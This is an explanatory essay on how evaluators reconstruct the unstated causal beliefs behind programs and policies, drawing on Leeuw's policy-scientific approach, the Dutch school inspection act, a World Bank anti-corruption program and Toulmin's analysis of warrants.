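# Reconstructing implicit program theories from documents, interviews and practice

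## Programs rest on causal beliefs that are often unwritten

A program theory is the set of causal beliefs that explain why a program's activities should produce its intended effects. A program can be any organized effort to change something, such as a school meals scheme, a law, a training course or a line of research. Dutch scholars, who did much of the early work on the subject, say "policy theory". Research teams and funders have a "theory of impact", an account of how their work will change the world. The people behind a program often leave some or all of its theory unstated, so evaluators, who study whether and why programs work, have to reconstruct it. A reconstruction is an analyst's explicit statement of those beliefs, pieced together from what the program's makers and staff have written, said and done.

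Evaluators usually restate a causal belief as an if-then proposition. "This course helps the unemployed" gives them little to check, but "If people finish this course, more employers will interview them" can turn out to be false. The second version also leads evaluators to ask why employers would do that.

### What a list of activities leaves out

Many organizations already have a logic model, a document that looks like a program theory. It is a row of boxes for inputs, activities, outputs and outcomes, connected by arrows. A logic model for a primary school breakfast club would list food, a hall and staff as inputs, serving breakfast before lessons as the activity, the number of children fed as the output, and better schoolwork as the outcome. It would not explain why eating breakfast at school should help a child learn more.

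Pawson and Tilley (2004), in *Realist Evaluation*, offered six possible explanations of how a school breakfast club might help. The food may help children concentrate who would otherwise start the day hungry. The club may gather children in one place during a chaotic half hour when some would otherwise loiter or stay away. It may let them use up their gossip and energy before lessons begin, or show a friendlier side of the school to pupils who dislike book learning. Teachers may use it to spot trouble early, and parents may get to know the staff. Pawson and Tilley also listed ways the same club could do harm, such as giving children a place to plan the day's misdeeds.

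Each of these is a mechanism, the process by which an activity has its effect, often through people's beliefs, wishes or opportunities. If the mechanism is relieving hunger, the club should do little for children who already eat well at home, and the school could hand out food at the classroom door instead. If the mechanism is getting children to school on time, the food hardly matters and an early football session might work as well. Two head teachers could run identical clubs with identical logic models but hold different beliefs about the mechanism, so that when money ran short, one would cut the early session and the other would cut the food.

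In a 1997 chapter, the American evaluation scholar Carol Weiss distinguished "implementation theory", an account of how staff carry out a program, from "programmatic theory", an account of how participants respond to it. In her example, pregnancies fall after contraceptive counseling. The counseling is the activity, and the mechanism might be what women learned from it, new confidence in their relationships, or a weakening of the taboo against family planning. Rogers (2007) revisited the chapter ten years later in *Theory-Based Evaluation* and found that many organizations that claimed to use program theory still had only an implementation theory, made up of about five boxes joined by unlabeled arrows. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *What is (good) program theory in international development?* makes much the same criticism of development programs.

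Mechanisms are harder to write down than activities, partly because people usually can't see them. In *Unpacking Black Boxes*, Astbury and Leeuw (2010) reviewed definitions from philosophy and social science and found three common traits: mechanisms are usually hidden, they depend on context, and they generate outcomes. Because mechanisms depend on context, they may not operate in some settings. Pawson and Tilley's example is prison education, which may give inmates real skills but still fail if they leave prison without a home or any chance of a job. Astbury and Leeuw also warned against mistaking a measurement for a mechanism. A score on a confidence questionnaire is an attempt to measure something that might explain why counseling and pregnancies are correlated, but evaluators still need to put the explanation into words.

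Pawson and Tilley held that the vast majority of social programs work only if people cooperate, which is why much of a program theory consists of beliefs about what other people will think and do. A campaign for brushing twice a day, for example, works only if people notice the advice, believe it and act on it. Fluoridated water is one of the few exceptions, because it protects the teeth of everyone who drinks it, whatever they think of it.

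### A false belief about Dutch municipal pay

Such beliefs can be expensive when they are wrong. Hoogerwerf (1984), in *Beleid berust op veronderstellingen* ("Policy rests on assumptions"), gives an example from the Netherlands, which revised the pay system for municipal staff in 1981. Small municipalities, with up to about 30,000 inhabitants, had complained that they could not compete with larger ones on salary, and the revision rested on the belief that larger towns were luring away their staff with higher pay. Researchers then found that at least one in three of the officials who left a small municipality had taken a job in another small municipality. By that time the revision had added an estimated 100 million guilders or more to municipal salaries.

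The finding does not rule out poaching, since up to two thirds of the leavers went somewhere other than a small municipality. Hoogerwerf granted that the claim about poaching may have been true of certain categories of staff. But it was not true of all of them, and the government had overhauled the whole pay system.

Hoogerwerf adapted a scheme from the American evaluators Freeman and Sherwood that helps to locate the mistake. It divides a policy theory into beliefs about what causes the problem, what the policy will do to those causes, and what it will do to the problem itself. Here the belief about causes was wrong, and carrying out the pay revision carefully could not have made up for that. An evaluator who checked only the logic model would have found the new scales in force and the money paid. If the belief had been written down as "if officials leave a small municipality, they go to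 a larger one", someone could have tested it beforehand by counting how many leavers took their next job in a larger municipality.

Hoogerwerf listed other Dutch policies of the period that rested on assumptions that had proved false. One assumption was that municipalities would spend all of a state investment subsidy on extra investment. Another was that more family doctors would be enough to reduce hospital admissions while the number of hospital beds stayed the same. He thought that wrong assumptions explained at least part of the failure of many policies. But he chose these cases to illustrate his argument, and he acknowledged that, as far as he knew, no evaluation of policy effects had yet measured the quality of a policy theory. The cases show that a false belief can make a policy fail, but not how often this happens.

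### What people say and what they act on

Asking people about these beliefs may not reveal the ones they act on. Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, who studied how professionals learn, argued in their 1974 book *Theory in Practice* that deliberate action always follows a theory of a simple form, which Gall (2001) quotes in *Implications of Argyris & Schon's Theory in Practice*: in situation S, if you intend consequence C, do A, given certain assumptions. A person asked how he would act in some situation usually answers with his espoused theory, the one he gives allegiance to and tells others. This may conflict with his theory-in-use, which actually governs what he does, and he may not know that it does.

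Infed's *Chris Argyris* gives the example of a professional who rushes out of a meeting, explaining that a client has a crisis. The espoused theory is that clients in trouble need a quick response. The theory-in-use may be that a trip to see a client brings relief from a dull meeting. The professional need not be lying. Argyris and Schön compared theories-in-use to grammar, whose rules people can follow when they speak without being able to state them.

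Argyris came to think the gap was nearly universal. Almost everyone in his studies acted to win, stay in control and avoid embarrassment, while most people, when asked, claimed to share control and test their views openly. As infed points out, Argyris and his associates did most of this research themselves. The research also concerns how people handle difficult dealings with colleagues, rather than what they believe about issues such as youth unemployment. It gives good reason to expect gaps between stated and operative program theories, but doesn't show how wide or common those gaps are.

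Hoogerwerf distinguished instead between the "spontaneous" policy theory, on which a policy actually rests, and the reconstructed theory that researchers recover. Espoused theory and theory-in-use both belong to the people who act, whereas a reconstruction is the analyst's product and may capture either of them, or neither. He acknowledged that in practice researchers can work only with assumptions stated or implied in documents and interviews, and he expected the arguments people give for a policy to overlap only partly with the assumptions under it. He defined a policy theory broadly, as all the assumptions that underlie a policy, including those about values and norms as well as causes. Ten years later, *Policy Theory as Argumentation* (Pröpper and Reneman, 1994) defined it as an actor's integrated set of assumptions about a policy. Under this definition, a single policy can have as many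 theories as it has people behind it.

Astbury and Leeuw's sketch of the thinking behind Megan's Law shows what a reconstruction can look like. Under this 1996 American law, authorities tell communities about released sex offenders living among them. On their account, public alarm leads officials to set up registers. Word about an offender then spreads to neighbors, teachers and police, who start to keep watch. The offender sees fewer opportunities and a greater risk of being caught, or feels shame, and does not reoffend. Each link can fail separately. If the information never reaches the right people, nobody keeps watch, and if it reaches people who react violently, the law produces vigilantes. Astbury and Leeuw offered this as a starting point for an evaluation and did not claim to show that any legislator held these beliefs in this form.

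### From Suchman to Leeuw

Astbury and Leeuw credit Edward Suchman as perhaps the first evaluator to press for this kind of inquiry. In *Evaluative Research* (1967), Suchman asked program staff to examine their grounds for believing that "activity A will produce effect B", and said that those who never did so were working as technicians rather than professionals. He also distinguished implementation failure, in which staff never carry out the planned activities, from theory failure, in which they do but the activities don't have the desired effect. The Dutch pay revision was a theory failure. Weiss went further in 1972 by diagramming several rival theories for one program, in which teachers visited pupils at home, and urged evaluators to collect data on each link.

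During the 1970s, researchers studying elections, organizations and political elites arrived at similar ideas, mostly under other names. Hoogerwerf counted more than a dozen terms, including "impact model", "cognitive map" and "assumptive worlds". In the Netherlands, the work grew into something like a school of thought in the 1980s. Frans Leeuw's 1983 study of population policy set out rules for turning the assumptions behind government measures into if-then propositions. Hans Bressers applied the concept to water quality policy, and Hoogerwerf's 1984 article surveyed the field.

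Leeuw returned to the problem in 2003 with *Reconstructing Program Theories*, which named three approaches. In the policy-scientific approach, an analyst recovers the theory from documents and interviews and uses argumentation analysis to fill in the unstated steps. In strategic assessment, opposed groups state, rate and debate their assumptions. The elicitation method uses indirect questions, observation and feedback to uncover people's mental models. Leeuw warned that a wrong reconstruction is dangerous. An evaluator who misstates the theory will test beliefs that nobody held, and may then condemn a sound program or approve a bad one.

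### Why nobody wrote it down

The risk of reconstructing a theory wrongly depends partly on why it is missing from the record. The European Commission's *Theory-Based Evaluation*, a guide that draws on material by Leeuw, warns that practitioners may leave out the core theory even in an interview, because it seems obvious to them or because they hold it tacitly. It advises pressing them to explain how their actions affect participants' choices. A theory omitted for these reasons is probably the easiest to recover, since its holders will recognize it once someone else puts it into words.

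Tacit beliefs are harder to reconstruct, because the people who hold them may not be able to state them readily. Many of these beliefs underlie small working decisions. Under Megan's Law, officials have to decide how far from an offender's home to notify people, and Pawson and Tilley report that one county set the distance by considering how far the offender had to go to buy cigarettes. This rule of thumb rests on a causal belief about where an offender spends time and whom he meets, and such rules seldom appear in policy documents. Argyris and Schön saw no particular need to state a theory-in-use while it serves its holder well. They thought stating it helps when someone is performing badly and cannot tell why.

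Politicians can have good reasons to keep a theory vague. One council member may support a youth center because it keeps teenagers off the streets and another because it teaches them a trade, but both can vote for a resolution about "strengthening young people." Hoogerwerf suggested, as a conjecture for others to test, that a simple, vague and appealing theory might win more support than a precise and correct one, and so do more for the policy's success. If he was right, an evaluator who insists on precision may undermine the agreement that got the program funded.

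Vague wording often hides real disagreement. According to Pawson and Tilley, the visions of policy-makers, practitioners and participants rarely match completely. Even members of one political party can hold opposite theories, as Hoogerwerf shows by citing a 1978 Dutch study of views on development aid. Among Christian Democrats who blamed the poverty of poor countries on outside forces such as exploitation and Western protectionism, 84 percent wanted more aid, compared with 19 percent of those who blamed conditions inside those countries. The causal belief may have shaped the view on aid, or people may have picked the explanation that suited a view they already had. We can't tell which from the percentages. Either way, a party document that set out one theory of poverty would have misrepresented many of the party's members.

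Finally, a program may have no underlying theory. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1959 that governments often proceed by small adjustments, with little or no reliance on theory. Weiss thought that people involved in complex initiatives were typically unclear about how change would unfold, and so paid little attention to the steps between their activities and a distant goal. This case is the hardest for an evaluator to detect, because a manager who has never considered why a program should work can still give a sensible answer when asked, and on paper that answer looks just like a belief that guided the program from the start.

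## Reading official documents for causal claims

A program's documents, unlike a manager's answers to an evaluator, were usually written before any evaluator was involved. But their writers had their own aims. A minister who sends parliament a memorandum about a bill needs votes, and will tend to give the reasons most likely to win them. Leeuw's policy-scientific approach consists largely of instructions for deriving testable causal beliefs from such reasons.

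### The steps of the policy-scientific approach

Ehren, Leeuw and Scheerens (2005), in *On the Impact of the Dutch Educational Supervision Act*, applied the approach to a law on school inspection and described it as five steps:

1. Search formal and informal documents for statements about why the problem needs solving, what the program's goals are and how the program will reach them. Statements about the "how" point to mechanisms.
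2. Compile these statements and link the mechanisms to the goals.
3. Rewrite the statements as if-then propositions, or in a similar form such as "the more x, the less y".
4. Look for gaps within and between the propositions, and fill them with warrants, the often unstated "because" that licenses the step from a reason to a conclusion.
5. Rewrite the warrants as if-then propositions as well, and draw a chart of the links, most of which will be causal.

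Certain phrases can help an analyst find causal claims. Leeuw's list includes "It is evident that x will work", "The only way to solve this problem is to..." and "Our institution's x years of experience tell us that...". The European Commission's guide adds "it is generally accepted that this option is...". Writers probably use such phrases when they are sure of a causal claim and don't intend to argue for it, so the surrounding text often relies on an unstated mechanism. But an analyst who searched only for these phrases would miss a lot, since none of the statements that Ehren and colleagues quote in their worked examples contains one.

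Spotting a mechanism also takes some knowledge of social science. Ehren and colleagues mention mechanisms such as the spread of innovations and cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. An analyst who reads that lighter inspection will motivate schools can recognize an incentive, then look up the research on incentives. Someone with different training might see a gesture of trust in the same sentence. Astbury and Leeuw cite a survey that found 24 definitions of "mechanism" in the work of 21 authors, so two analysts may well label the same passage differently.

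Only the fourth step goes beyond the text. Suppose a report predicts that an organization will do no better next year because it has not improved in five years. The warrant is that past performance is the best predictor of future performance. If the report does not state this warrant, the analyst has to infer it, and several may fit.

Leeuw published an earlier version in 1983 as seven rules, which Hoogerwerf reproduces. The analyst writes out the intended effect as precisely as possible, sorts the government's measures by the behavioral mechanism that should produce the effect, and states the connections in if-then form, using the government's written information wherever possible. The analyst then tries to arrange these propositions into a system where one follows from another. Finally, the analyst draws up criteria from the literature on what makes a good theory and judges the policy theory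 by them.

The 1983 rules start from the goal and work back to the measures, whereas the later steps start from what the documents say about how the program will work. The later steps also include a procedure for filling gaps in the reasoning. An analyst following the 1983 rules would notice when one proposition didn't follow from another, but the rules as Hoogerwerf gives them have no step for supplying what is missing.

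Published versions count the steps differently. The European Commission's guide says there are six but lists seven, because it makes the tell-tale phrasings a separate step and ends with evaluation, which Ehren and colleagues treat as a separate phase. There is good reason to keep evaluation separate, since an analyst who judges a theory while still reconstructing it may be tempted to repair its weak links. Hoogerwerf made the same distinction when he remarked that Leeuw's last two rules concerned evaluating a policy theory, not reconstructing it. Some clients would welcome the repairs, and the guide warns of policy-makers who ask evaluators to "enrich" thin assumptions so that a policy made largely for show acquires an impressive theory.

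### From parliamentary papers to propositions

The Educational Supervision Act took effect in the Netherlands in January 2003. At the time, 72 inspectors made 2,265 visits a year to primary schools. Each school had a half-day visit every year and a two-day visit every four years, or sooner if the short visit turned up defects. On the longer visits, inspectors watched lessons and interviewed teachers, parents and pupils. They then gave the school their judgment and published a report online. They worked from a framework that mixed legal requirements, which schools had to meet to receive state funding, with quality standards, which schools were free to ignore.

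Ehren and colleagues wanted to predict whether the new system would improve schools. They read the Ministry of Education's 1999 memorandum "Variety and Guarantee", which sketched the system, the explanatory memorandum to the act, and the minutes of both houses of parliament. They preferred to start with documents rather than interviews, partly because people tend to express themselves more consistently in documents. They also noted that the explanatory memorandum and the minutes are vital for interpreting the act if someone challenges it in court. Nearly all of the article's 43 endnotes give the page of the parliamentary papers or memoranda behind an assumption, so readers can check the interpretation against the original.

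Ehren and colleagues began one of their worked examples with a single sentence from the minutes of the Senate: "Compliance control will focus on ensuring a certain level of quality." They rewrote it as the proposition that if the inspectorate checks whether schools comply with the law, schools will eventually reach a satisfactory level of quality. They regarded this as an easy case that needed only some sharpening, but their rewording changed a statement of what inspectors will aim for into a prediction that they will succeed.

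Other propositions combine several statements. Ehren and colleagues based one on three statements: the inspectorate should encourage schools to take responsibility for improving their quality; a school, as a "learning organization", should bear the main responsibility for monitoring and improving itself; and the reward of lighter and less frequent inspection will motivate schools to build good systems of quality assurance. The combined proposition is that if the inspectorate reduces inspection of schools that have such a system and provide good education, schools will develop such systems.

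Only the statement about rewards makes a causal claim. The other two are about who ought to be responsible. The statement about rewards also names the mechanism, schools' wish for fewer visits, which the finished proposition leaves out. Testing the proposition as worded could show that schools had built quality systems, but not whether they had done so to get fewer visits.

Working in this way, Ehren and colleagues arrived at three main assumptions:

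- If the inspectorate assesses the quality of schools, they will reach a satisfactory level and offer more "added value".
- If it practices "proportional inspection", visiting schools less when they have sound quality systems of their own, they will offer more added value.
- If it publishes its findings in an accessible form, they will offer more added value.

Added value here means how far a school brings its pupils up to the level it could expect given their starting point, while limiting how many leave or repeat a year. Each assumption summarizes a longer causal chain. Proportional inspection, for instance, was expected to improve results in two ways. Schools that monitored themselves would find and correct their own weak points, and inspectors would have more time for weak schools. Publication was also expected to work in two ways. Parents who read a poor report might press the school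 to improve. Or they might choose another school, and schools that saw good schools prosper would try harder.

The chain for quality assessment is the one that the article sets out in full. Somewhat condensed, it begins as follows, with the original numbering:

- 1.1 If inspectors assess a school, they will use a framework that covers its added value and the standards it needs to achieve it.
- 1.2 If the framework covers these things, schools will find it realistic and relevant.
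- 1.3 If schools find it realistic and relevant, they will hand over all the information that inspectors need.
- 1.4 If inspectors have this information, they can tell schools about their strengths and weaknesses.
- 1.5 If strong schools receive this feedback, they will improve on their own.
- 1.7 If weak schools receive it, they will use it to improve, provided that inspectors make clear what happens next and how the school can do better.

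Proposition 1.2 is hard to believe as it stands, since a framework could cover added value thoroughly and still strike teachers as absurd. Its two warrants are that the framework should be feasible, because organizations representing schools had helped to develop it, and that schools will support a framework developed in this way. Proposition 1.1 reports how inspectors work and hardly describes a cause and an effect. But writing out the chain shows how much depends on schools cooperating. If they conceal their problems, 1.3 fails and the feedback in 1.4 will be wrong.

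Ehren and colleagues then took a first list of assumptions to 14 people responsible for the original statements: members of parliament, staff of the ministry and the inspectorate, and members of the Educational Council, which advises the government. They asked each person whether the assumptions fitted the intention of the act and, if not, why not. This participant check led to one change. The draft had treated inspection of legal requirements and inspection of quality standards separately, and the final version merged them into "inspection of school quality". How strongly such broad agreement supports the list depends on what a participant check can prove.

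### Judging a theory against existing research

Once evaluators have reconstructed a program's theory, they can test it with new data, compare it with rival theories, or refine it over several rounds with the people involved. The cheapest option is to compare it with existing research, which they can do before the program starts. The US General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, had a procedure for this called the prospective evaluation synthesis. Its analysts read a proposal closely to work out its implied goals and assumptions. They then asked whether it should logically work, whether it could work in practice, and whether similar efforts had worked before.

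One of the clearest examples in the European Commission's guide concerns cocaine smuggling. Criminal gangs were paying poor young men several thousand euros to fly from the Dutch Antilles to Amsterdam with small balls of the drug in their stomachs. The Dutch government had reduced this smuggling by checking nearly every passenger from certain regions, but the checks were expensive. Officials wondered whether a campaign about the medical dangers and the risk of arrest might achieve the same result for less money. The researcher Kruisbergen gathered evaluations of campaigns that used fear to change health behavior, such as smoking and dangerous drinking, and identified the conditions under which they had worked. He compared these with what was known about the smugglers. Crucial conditions were missing, so he judged the campaign's chance of preventing smuggling to be small to very small.

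Kruisbergen had a single mechanism to check. Ehren and colleagues had dozens of linked assumptions, and asked whether they were consistent, complete and realistic.

They found several inconsistencies. Weak schools had to draw up improvement plans for the inspectorate to assess, yet improvement was voluntary for any school that met its legal requirements. The framework combined legal requirements with voluntary standards, so some schools might think an optional improvement plan was compulsory. Under the memorandum, schools were meant to develop their own standards of quality, suited to their pupils, but the inspectorate would reward them with fewer visits only if their systems produced reliable information on the inspectorate's indicators.

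The documents were incomplete. They never defined "a satisfactory level of educational quality" or a weak school, although the theory prescribed different treatment for weak and strong schools.

Their doubts about realism drew on much research. Feedback does not automatically lead to improvement. Schools have to find it relevant and clear, and it helps if inspectors explain both the cause of a problem and its remedy. In earlier studies, schools that changed after an inspection had mainly worked on matters such as rules for pupils' behavior, examination strategies and management. Inspection had not affected teaching methods or educational goals. Some British studies found that results fell in the year of the inspection.

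The assumptions about parents had the weakest support. Only 2 percent of parents, most of them highly educated, used pupils' learning results as a criterion for choosing a school. Distance, cost and religion mattered more. When parents did suggest improvements, these were usually about things like timetables, and schools seldom acted on them. Schools had little reason to act under the Dutch funding system, since weak schools still got enough pupils and weak teachers kept their salaries.

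Some of this evidence fits the act imperfectly. The 2 percent comes from a Dutch publication on performance indicators in secondary education, but the reconstruction concerns primary schools. At least some of the British evidence also comes from secondary schools. The Dutch figure dates from 2001, before the act took effect, and Ehren and colleagues allowed that parents might behave differently once more of them used the internet. Even a small share of parents might worry a school if they all left at once, although the funding system makes this less likely. The evidence shows that policy-makers shouldn't have counted on parents, but not that publishing reports would have no effect.

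Ehren and colleagues also pointed to side effects that the documents left out. Schools have no incentive to show inspectors their weak points. Teachers prepare lessons better when an inspector is coming, and some schools had transferred pupils who were likely to do badly or kept them out of tests. Schools might also plan their teaching around the inspectorate's indicators and stop trying anything the framework didn't cover.

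### What later research found about Dutch inspection

Two years later, Luginbuhl, Webbink and de Wolf (2007), in *Do School Inspections Improve Primary School Performance?*, compared inspection visits with pupils' test scores. They did the study for CPB, the Dutch government's economic research bureau, although de Wolf worked for the inspectorate. CPB reported that scores on the Cito test, taken at the end of primary school, rose by a total of 0.2 to 0.3 points on average in the two years after a visit. This is a very small gain on a scale from 501 to 550. It was larger after more intensive visits, and larger in arithmetic than in language.

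The journal version shows that a slight effect came from the first of two methods, a fixed effects model, which essentially compares each school with itself at different times. This removes lasting differences between schools but not temporary ones. A school that gets an intensive visit after an unusually bad year would probably have recovered somewhat anyway. The estimate also covers only visits, so it is relevant to the assumption about assessing schools but does not test those about publication and proportional inspection.

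*Information shocks in primary schools* cites a 2012 review by Klerks, which identified fourteen relevant articles and found little evidence that inspections improve the quality of education, at least directly. Most studies across countries have found no effect on pupils' achievement. Timing may explain part of this, since a school can replace its principal within months of a bad report, but any benefit to test scores will take longer to appear. For the same reason, the fall in British results in the year of a visit is weak evidence about the long-run effects of inspection.

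The doubts about feedback have held up fairly well. Ehren returned to the subject with Perryman and Shackleton in *Setting expectations for good education*, which analyzed two years of survey answers from Dutch principals and teachers. They found that inspection drove change mainly indirectly. Schools responded less to feedback than to clear expectations about what good education is, which principals felt under pressure to meet. The study relied on what people in schools reported doing, so it doesn't show that pupils learned more as a result.

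If the survey is right, the framework itself causes much of the improvement in schools, perhaps before an inspector arrives. In the chain above, from the 2005 reconstruction, inspectors use the framework to collect information and give feedback, and the feedback is what improves schools. Ehren and colleagues had noticed that schools might plan their teaching around the framework, but they counted this as a harmful side effect. It could be both harmful and helpful, because a school that adopts the inspectorate's idea of a good lesson may teach better and also give up on ideas of its own.

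*Navigating between protocols and principles* suggests that inspecting schools by broad principles rather than detailed rules helps to raise quality, because teachers' aspirations and autonomy reinforce each other. This finding comes from group model building, in which people who know a system build a model of it together. A model built this way partly restates what its builders already believed, so it isn't much of an independent test of the claim.

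There is also some evidence of the side effects. In one later sample, 5.5 percent of Dutch schools broke the guidelines for administering the test, and a third excluded at least one pupil from it. These figures don't show that inspection was the cause, since schools have other reasons to want good scores and some exclusions may be legitimate.

The skeptical predictions of 2005 did reasonably well. The gain was small, and feedback was not the main route to it. But Ehren and colleagues never said how large an effect they expected, so a somewhat larger gain would hardly have refuted them. They also thought it made little sense to base research into a program's effects on a theory already found to be inconsistent, incomplete and unrealistic. The survey suggests that such research can be useful. Feedback was among the weakest parts of the theory, and by comparing it with other routes, researchers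 found one that seemed to matter more.

A later Dutch program, called "educational governance", also relied on parents, encouraging them to help supervise schools through boards of trustees. In 2009, Janssens and de Wolf reconstructed the theory behind it and compared its main assumptions with recent research. According to the European Commission's guide, they found a flaw that threatened the policy's effectiveness and a risk that the interests of the people involved would conflict.

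### The World Bank's anti-corruption program

Leeuw also applied this kind of analysis to international aid. In 1999, he published a study with van Gils and Kreft of the logic behind a World Bank anti-corruption program and its effects to date. The Bank kept revising its approach, and *Fighting governmental corruption* (Klein Haarhuis and Leeuw, 2004) reconstructed and assessed the latest version of its training program, which combined reform from the top with pressure from below.

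Klein Haarhuis and Leeuw found that several of the program's core methods, including strengthening civil society and privatizing state-owned companies, had unintended consequences. The research supporting the theory came mostly from particular cases and held only under certain conditions. For example, many of the reforms need a minimum of civil and political liberty, and a communications network good enough for people to hear about wrongdoing. Documents written for use in many countries are likely to leave such conditions out. Klein Haarhuis and Leeuw concluded that the Bank needed indicators to judge whether a national anti-corruption policy suited that country's conditions.

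The program ran in seven African countries, whose governments put only parts of it into their national action plans. Benin and Tanzania made relatively many far-reaching decisions against corruption, while Malawi and Uganda made none. Tanzania's reforms seem to have been related to its heavy dependence on foreign aid. If so, its government may have adopted them to satisfy donors, regardless of what officials had learned in training. An analyst with only the program's own documents would have had trouble predicting that some governments would act and others wouldn't.

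Evaluators of anti-corruption work still have many program theories to reconstruct. U4's *Evaluating anti-corruption interventions*, from a research center in Norway, found that a large majority of the programs it examined had no written account of how their activities should lead to results (a theory of change).

### What official texts can't settle

Official documents are most useful for establishing who claimed what, and when. The 1999 memorandum appeared two and a half years before the government published the act, so its reasons can't have been invented afterward to fit the results. Its claims are also official, and a minister who has told parliament that parents will use inspection reports can't easily deny having relied on that assumption.

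The consistency that Ehren and colleagues valued in documents is hard to interpret, because officials revise a memorandum many times before it reaches parliament and may remove disagreements along the way. Minutes preserve more of the argument, but an analyst who combines several people's remarks into one proposition may produce one that none of them believed.

Documents also limit what a reconstruction can cover. Ehren and colleagues left out inspectors' competence because the law didn't regulate it, though they listed it among the things that could decide whether inspection worked. They quoted an earlier Dutch author, Elte, who held that informal assumptions influence organizations more than formal intentions do. If so, the beliefs that matter most in a school visit may be the inspector's, which aren't in the parliamentary papers.

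Sometimes the documents barely mention a theory. Van der Knaap, Leeuw and two colleagues had this problem when they reviewed 48 publications on 36 violence prevention programs, most of them in schools. Two researchers read each publication for explicit and implicit remarks about mechanisms. Where these were scarce, they looked at what the evaluators had measured. If the evaluators had measured pupils' knowledge and attitudes, the researchers inferred that the program's designers expected new knowledge and attitudes to change behavior. This inference is reasonable but weak, because an evaluator may choose a questionnaire because it is easy to use.

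Ehren and colleagues worried that the drafters of a law don't always have causes and effects in mind, so an analyst who searches the text for links between means and goals may distort their intentions or produce a model that doesn't match reality. This could happen with the study's own material. The Dutch constitution protects freedom of education, and a politician may say on principle that schools should be responsible for their own quality, without believing that this will raise test scores. If the analyst rewrites the remark as "if schools are responsible for their own quality, they will improve", it becomes a causal claim that the politician never made. The policy may then look inconsistent, because inspectors also step in when schools are weak. Ehren and colleagues traced all the inconsistencies they found to freedom of education, and some of these may be compromises between a principle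 and a goal rather than errors in causal reasoning.

Hoogerwerf had allowed for this by dividing the assumptions behind a policy into those that link means to ends, causes to effects, and principles to norms or situations. He advised analysts to rewrite statements of principle as causal propositions only where possible, and to keep the rest as a separate normative framework. He also suggested recording how sure people were of each link. Both precautions would have helped here, since a minister could write "Schools will improve" out of either certainty or hope. Ehren and colleagues relied on their participant check to catch distortions, but the people they interviewed were responding to statements that the researchers had already put into causal form.

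## Filling in the unstated steps of an argument

An analyst who rewords a statement may introduce some of his own ideas. The risk is greater when he supplies a missing warrant, because the belief he writes down may appear nowhere in the documents. Ehren and colleagues note that this part of Leeuw's procedure comes partly from the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose 1958 book *The Uses of Argument* described how people support their claims.

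In Toulmin's own example, someone claims that Harry is a British subject and, when challenged, offers the data that Harry was born in Bermuda. The warrant connecting the two is the general rule that people born in Bermuda are British subjects. If a listener doubts the rule, the speaker can give its backing, the nationality law then in force. A qualifier such as "presumably" shows how firmly the speaker can draw the conclusion. A rebuttal names the exceptions, such as when both of Harry's parents were foreigners.

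The Dutch proposal to frighten cocaine couriers has the same form. The European Commission's guide mentions leaflets, mass media and local media as ways of reaching people who might swallow the drug.

| Part | In the courier proposal |
|---|---|
| Claim | The campaign will reduce smuggling by swallowers. |
| Data | It will tell potential couriers about the medical dangers and the likelihood of arrest. |
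| Warrant | People who come to fear the consequences of an act do not do it. |
| Backing | Campaigns against smoking and drinking have worked by frightening people. |
| Qualifier | Probably |
| Rebuttal | Unless someone is forcing the courier to fly, or the courier needs the money too badly. |

Only the claim and the data come from the proposal. The rest is reconstruction, and another analyst might fill in those rows differently.

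### Why the warrant goes missing

Toulmin observed that people appeal to data explicitly and to warrants implicitly. A skeptical listener usually asks "What have you got to go on?", and the speaker answers with data. Listeners less often ask "How do you get there?", which calls for a warrant. Toulmin added that argument could hardly begin if people insisted on a defense of every warrant. Aristotle had already noted that a speaker can omit a premise when the audience will supply it. For example, a memorandum would seem padded if an official wrote in it that people avoid things that frighten them.

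Leaving out a warrant also shields it from challenge. Its backing is usually missing too, since nobody defends an unstated rule. Politicians have a further reason to leave out the qualifier and the rebuttal. The Dutch researchers Gallhofer and Saris analyzed cabinet minutes and other papers, and Hoogerwerf reports Saris's impression that politicians try to make an argument acceptable by omitting whatever would complicate it. Couriers who fly under threat are one such complication.

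An analyst should look for a stated warrant before inventing one. In the Dutch inspection case, policy-makers expected schools to improve once inspectors pointed out their weaknesses, because they saw schools as willing to change. Trimbos-instituut's *Adviesrapport effectieve preventie van jeugdcriminaliteit* (2026), a Dutch report on preventing youth crime, also states the reasoning behind present-day awareness campaigns, which is that young people will make wiser choices once they are aware of the dangers of what they do. This is close to the courier campaign's warrant, but a report from 2026 can't show what officials believed almost two decades earlier.

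### How much belief to attribute

When nobody has stated the warrant, the analyst has to decide how strong to make it. The most cautious option is to join the data to the claim with an "if", as in "If the campaign warns potential couriers about the dangers, fewer of them will smuggle cocaine."

The conditional "if D, then C", where D is the data and C is the claim, is the weakest premise that makes the argument valid. Any premise that entails C when combined with D also entails this conditional by itself. So officials who thought that the warnings guaranteed the result had to accept the conditional, whatever else they believed, and those who thought the warnings would probably produce the result had to accept a version with "probably" in it.

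The conditional only repeats the step it should explain, and nobody could test it without running the campaign. Because it is already an if-then proposition, an analyst who followed Leeuw's steps mechanically could enter it in the chart and believe the gap was closed.

A more general premise would be that people who learn that an act could kill them or send them to prison will not do it. This gives a reason, and an analyst can compare it with research on smokers and drunk drivers. But officials may never have believed it. They may only have thought that young men on the islands did not know how dangerous the balls were. Hardly anyone would accept the still more general premise that people avoid whatever frightens them, because rock climbers, for example, do not.

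The argumentation theorists Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst called the bare conditional the "logical minimum" and advised analysts to seek the "pragmatic optimum" instead. They reasoned that people who offer an argument normally mean to contribute something, and the logical minimum treats them as having added nothing. The analyst should therefore make the premise as general and informative as the context supports, without attributing commitments that conflict with what the person has said. If little is known about the context, the analyst should stay closer to the minimum. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst treated the missing piece as a premise, while Toulmin thought of a warrant as a license to draw an inference, but an evaluator writes an if-then proposition either way.

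In the courier case, the context includes the several thousand euros that gangs paid and the poverty of the young men they recruited. A reasonable candidate for the pragmatic optimum is that if a poor young man comes to expect death or arrest, his fear will outweigh the money. This premise is narrower than a law about all people, and it makes explicit the comparison between fear and payment on which the argument depends. But if officials had not thought about the payment, even this premise would attribute to them reasoning they had not done.

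Officials may have thought that either danger alone would deter a courier, or that only the two together would. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst called the first kind of argumentation "multiple" and the second "coordinative". The difference matters to an evaluator testing the theory, because evidence against one danger defeats the argument if both are needed, but leaves the other reason intact if each is enough on its own.

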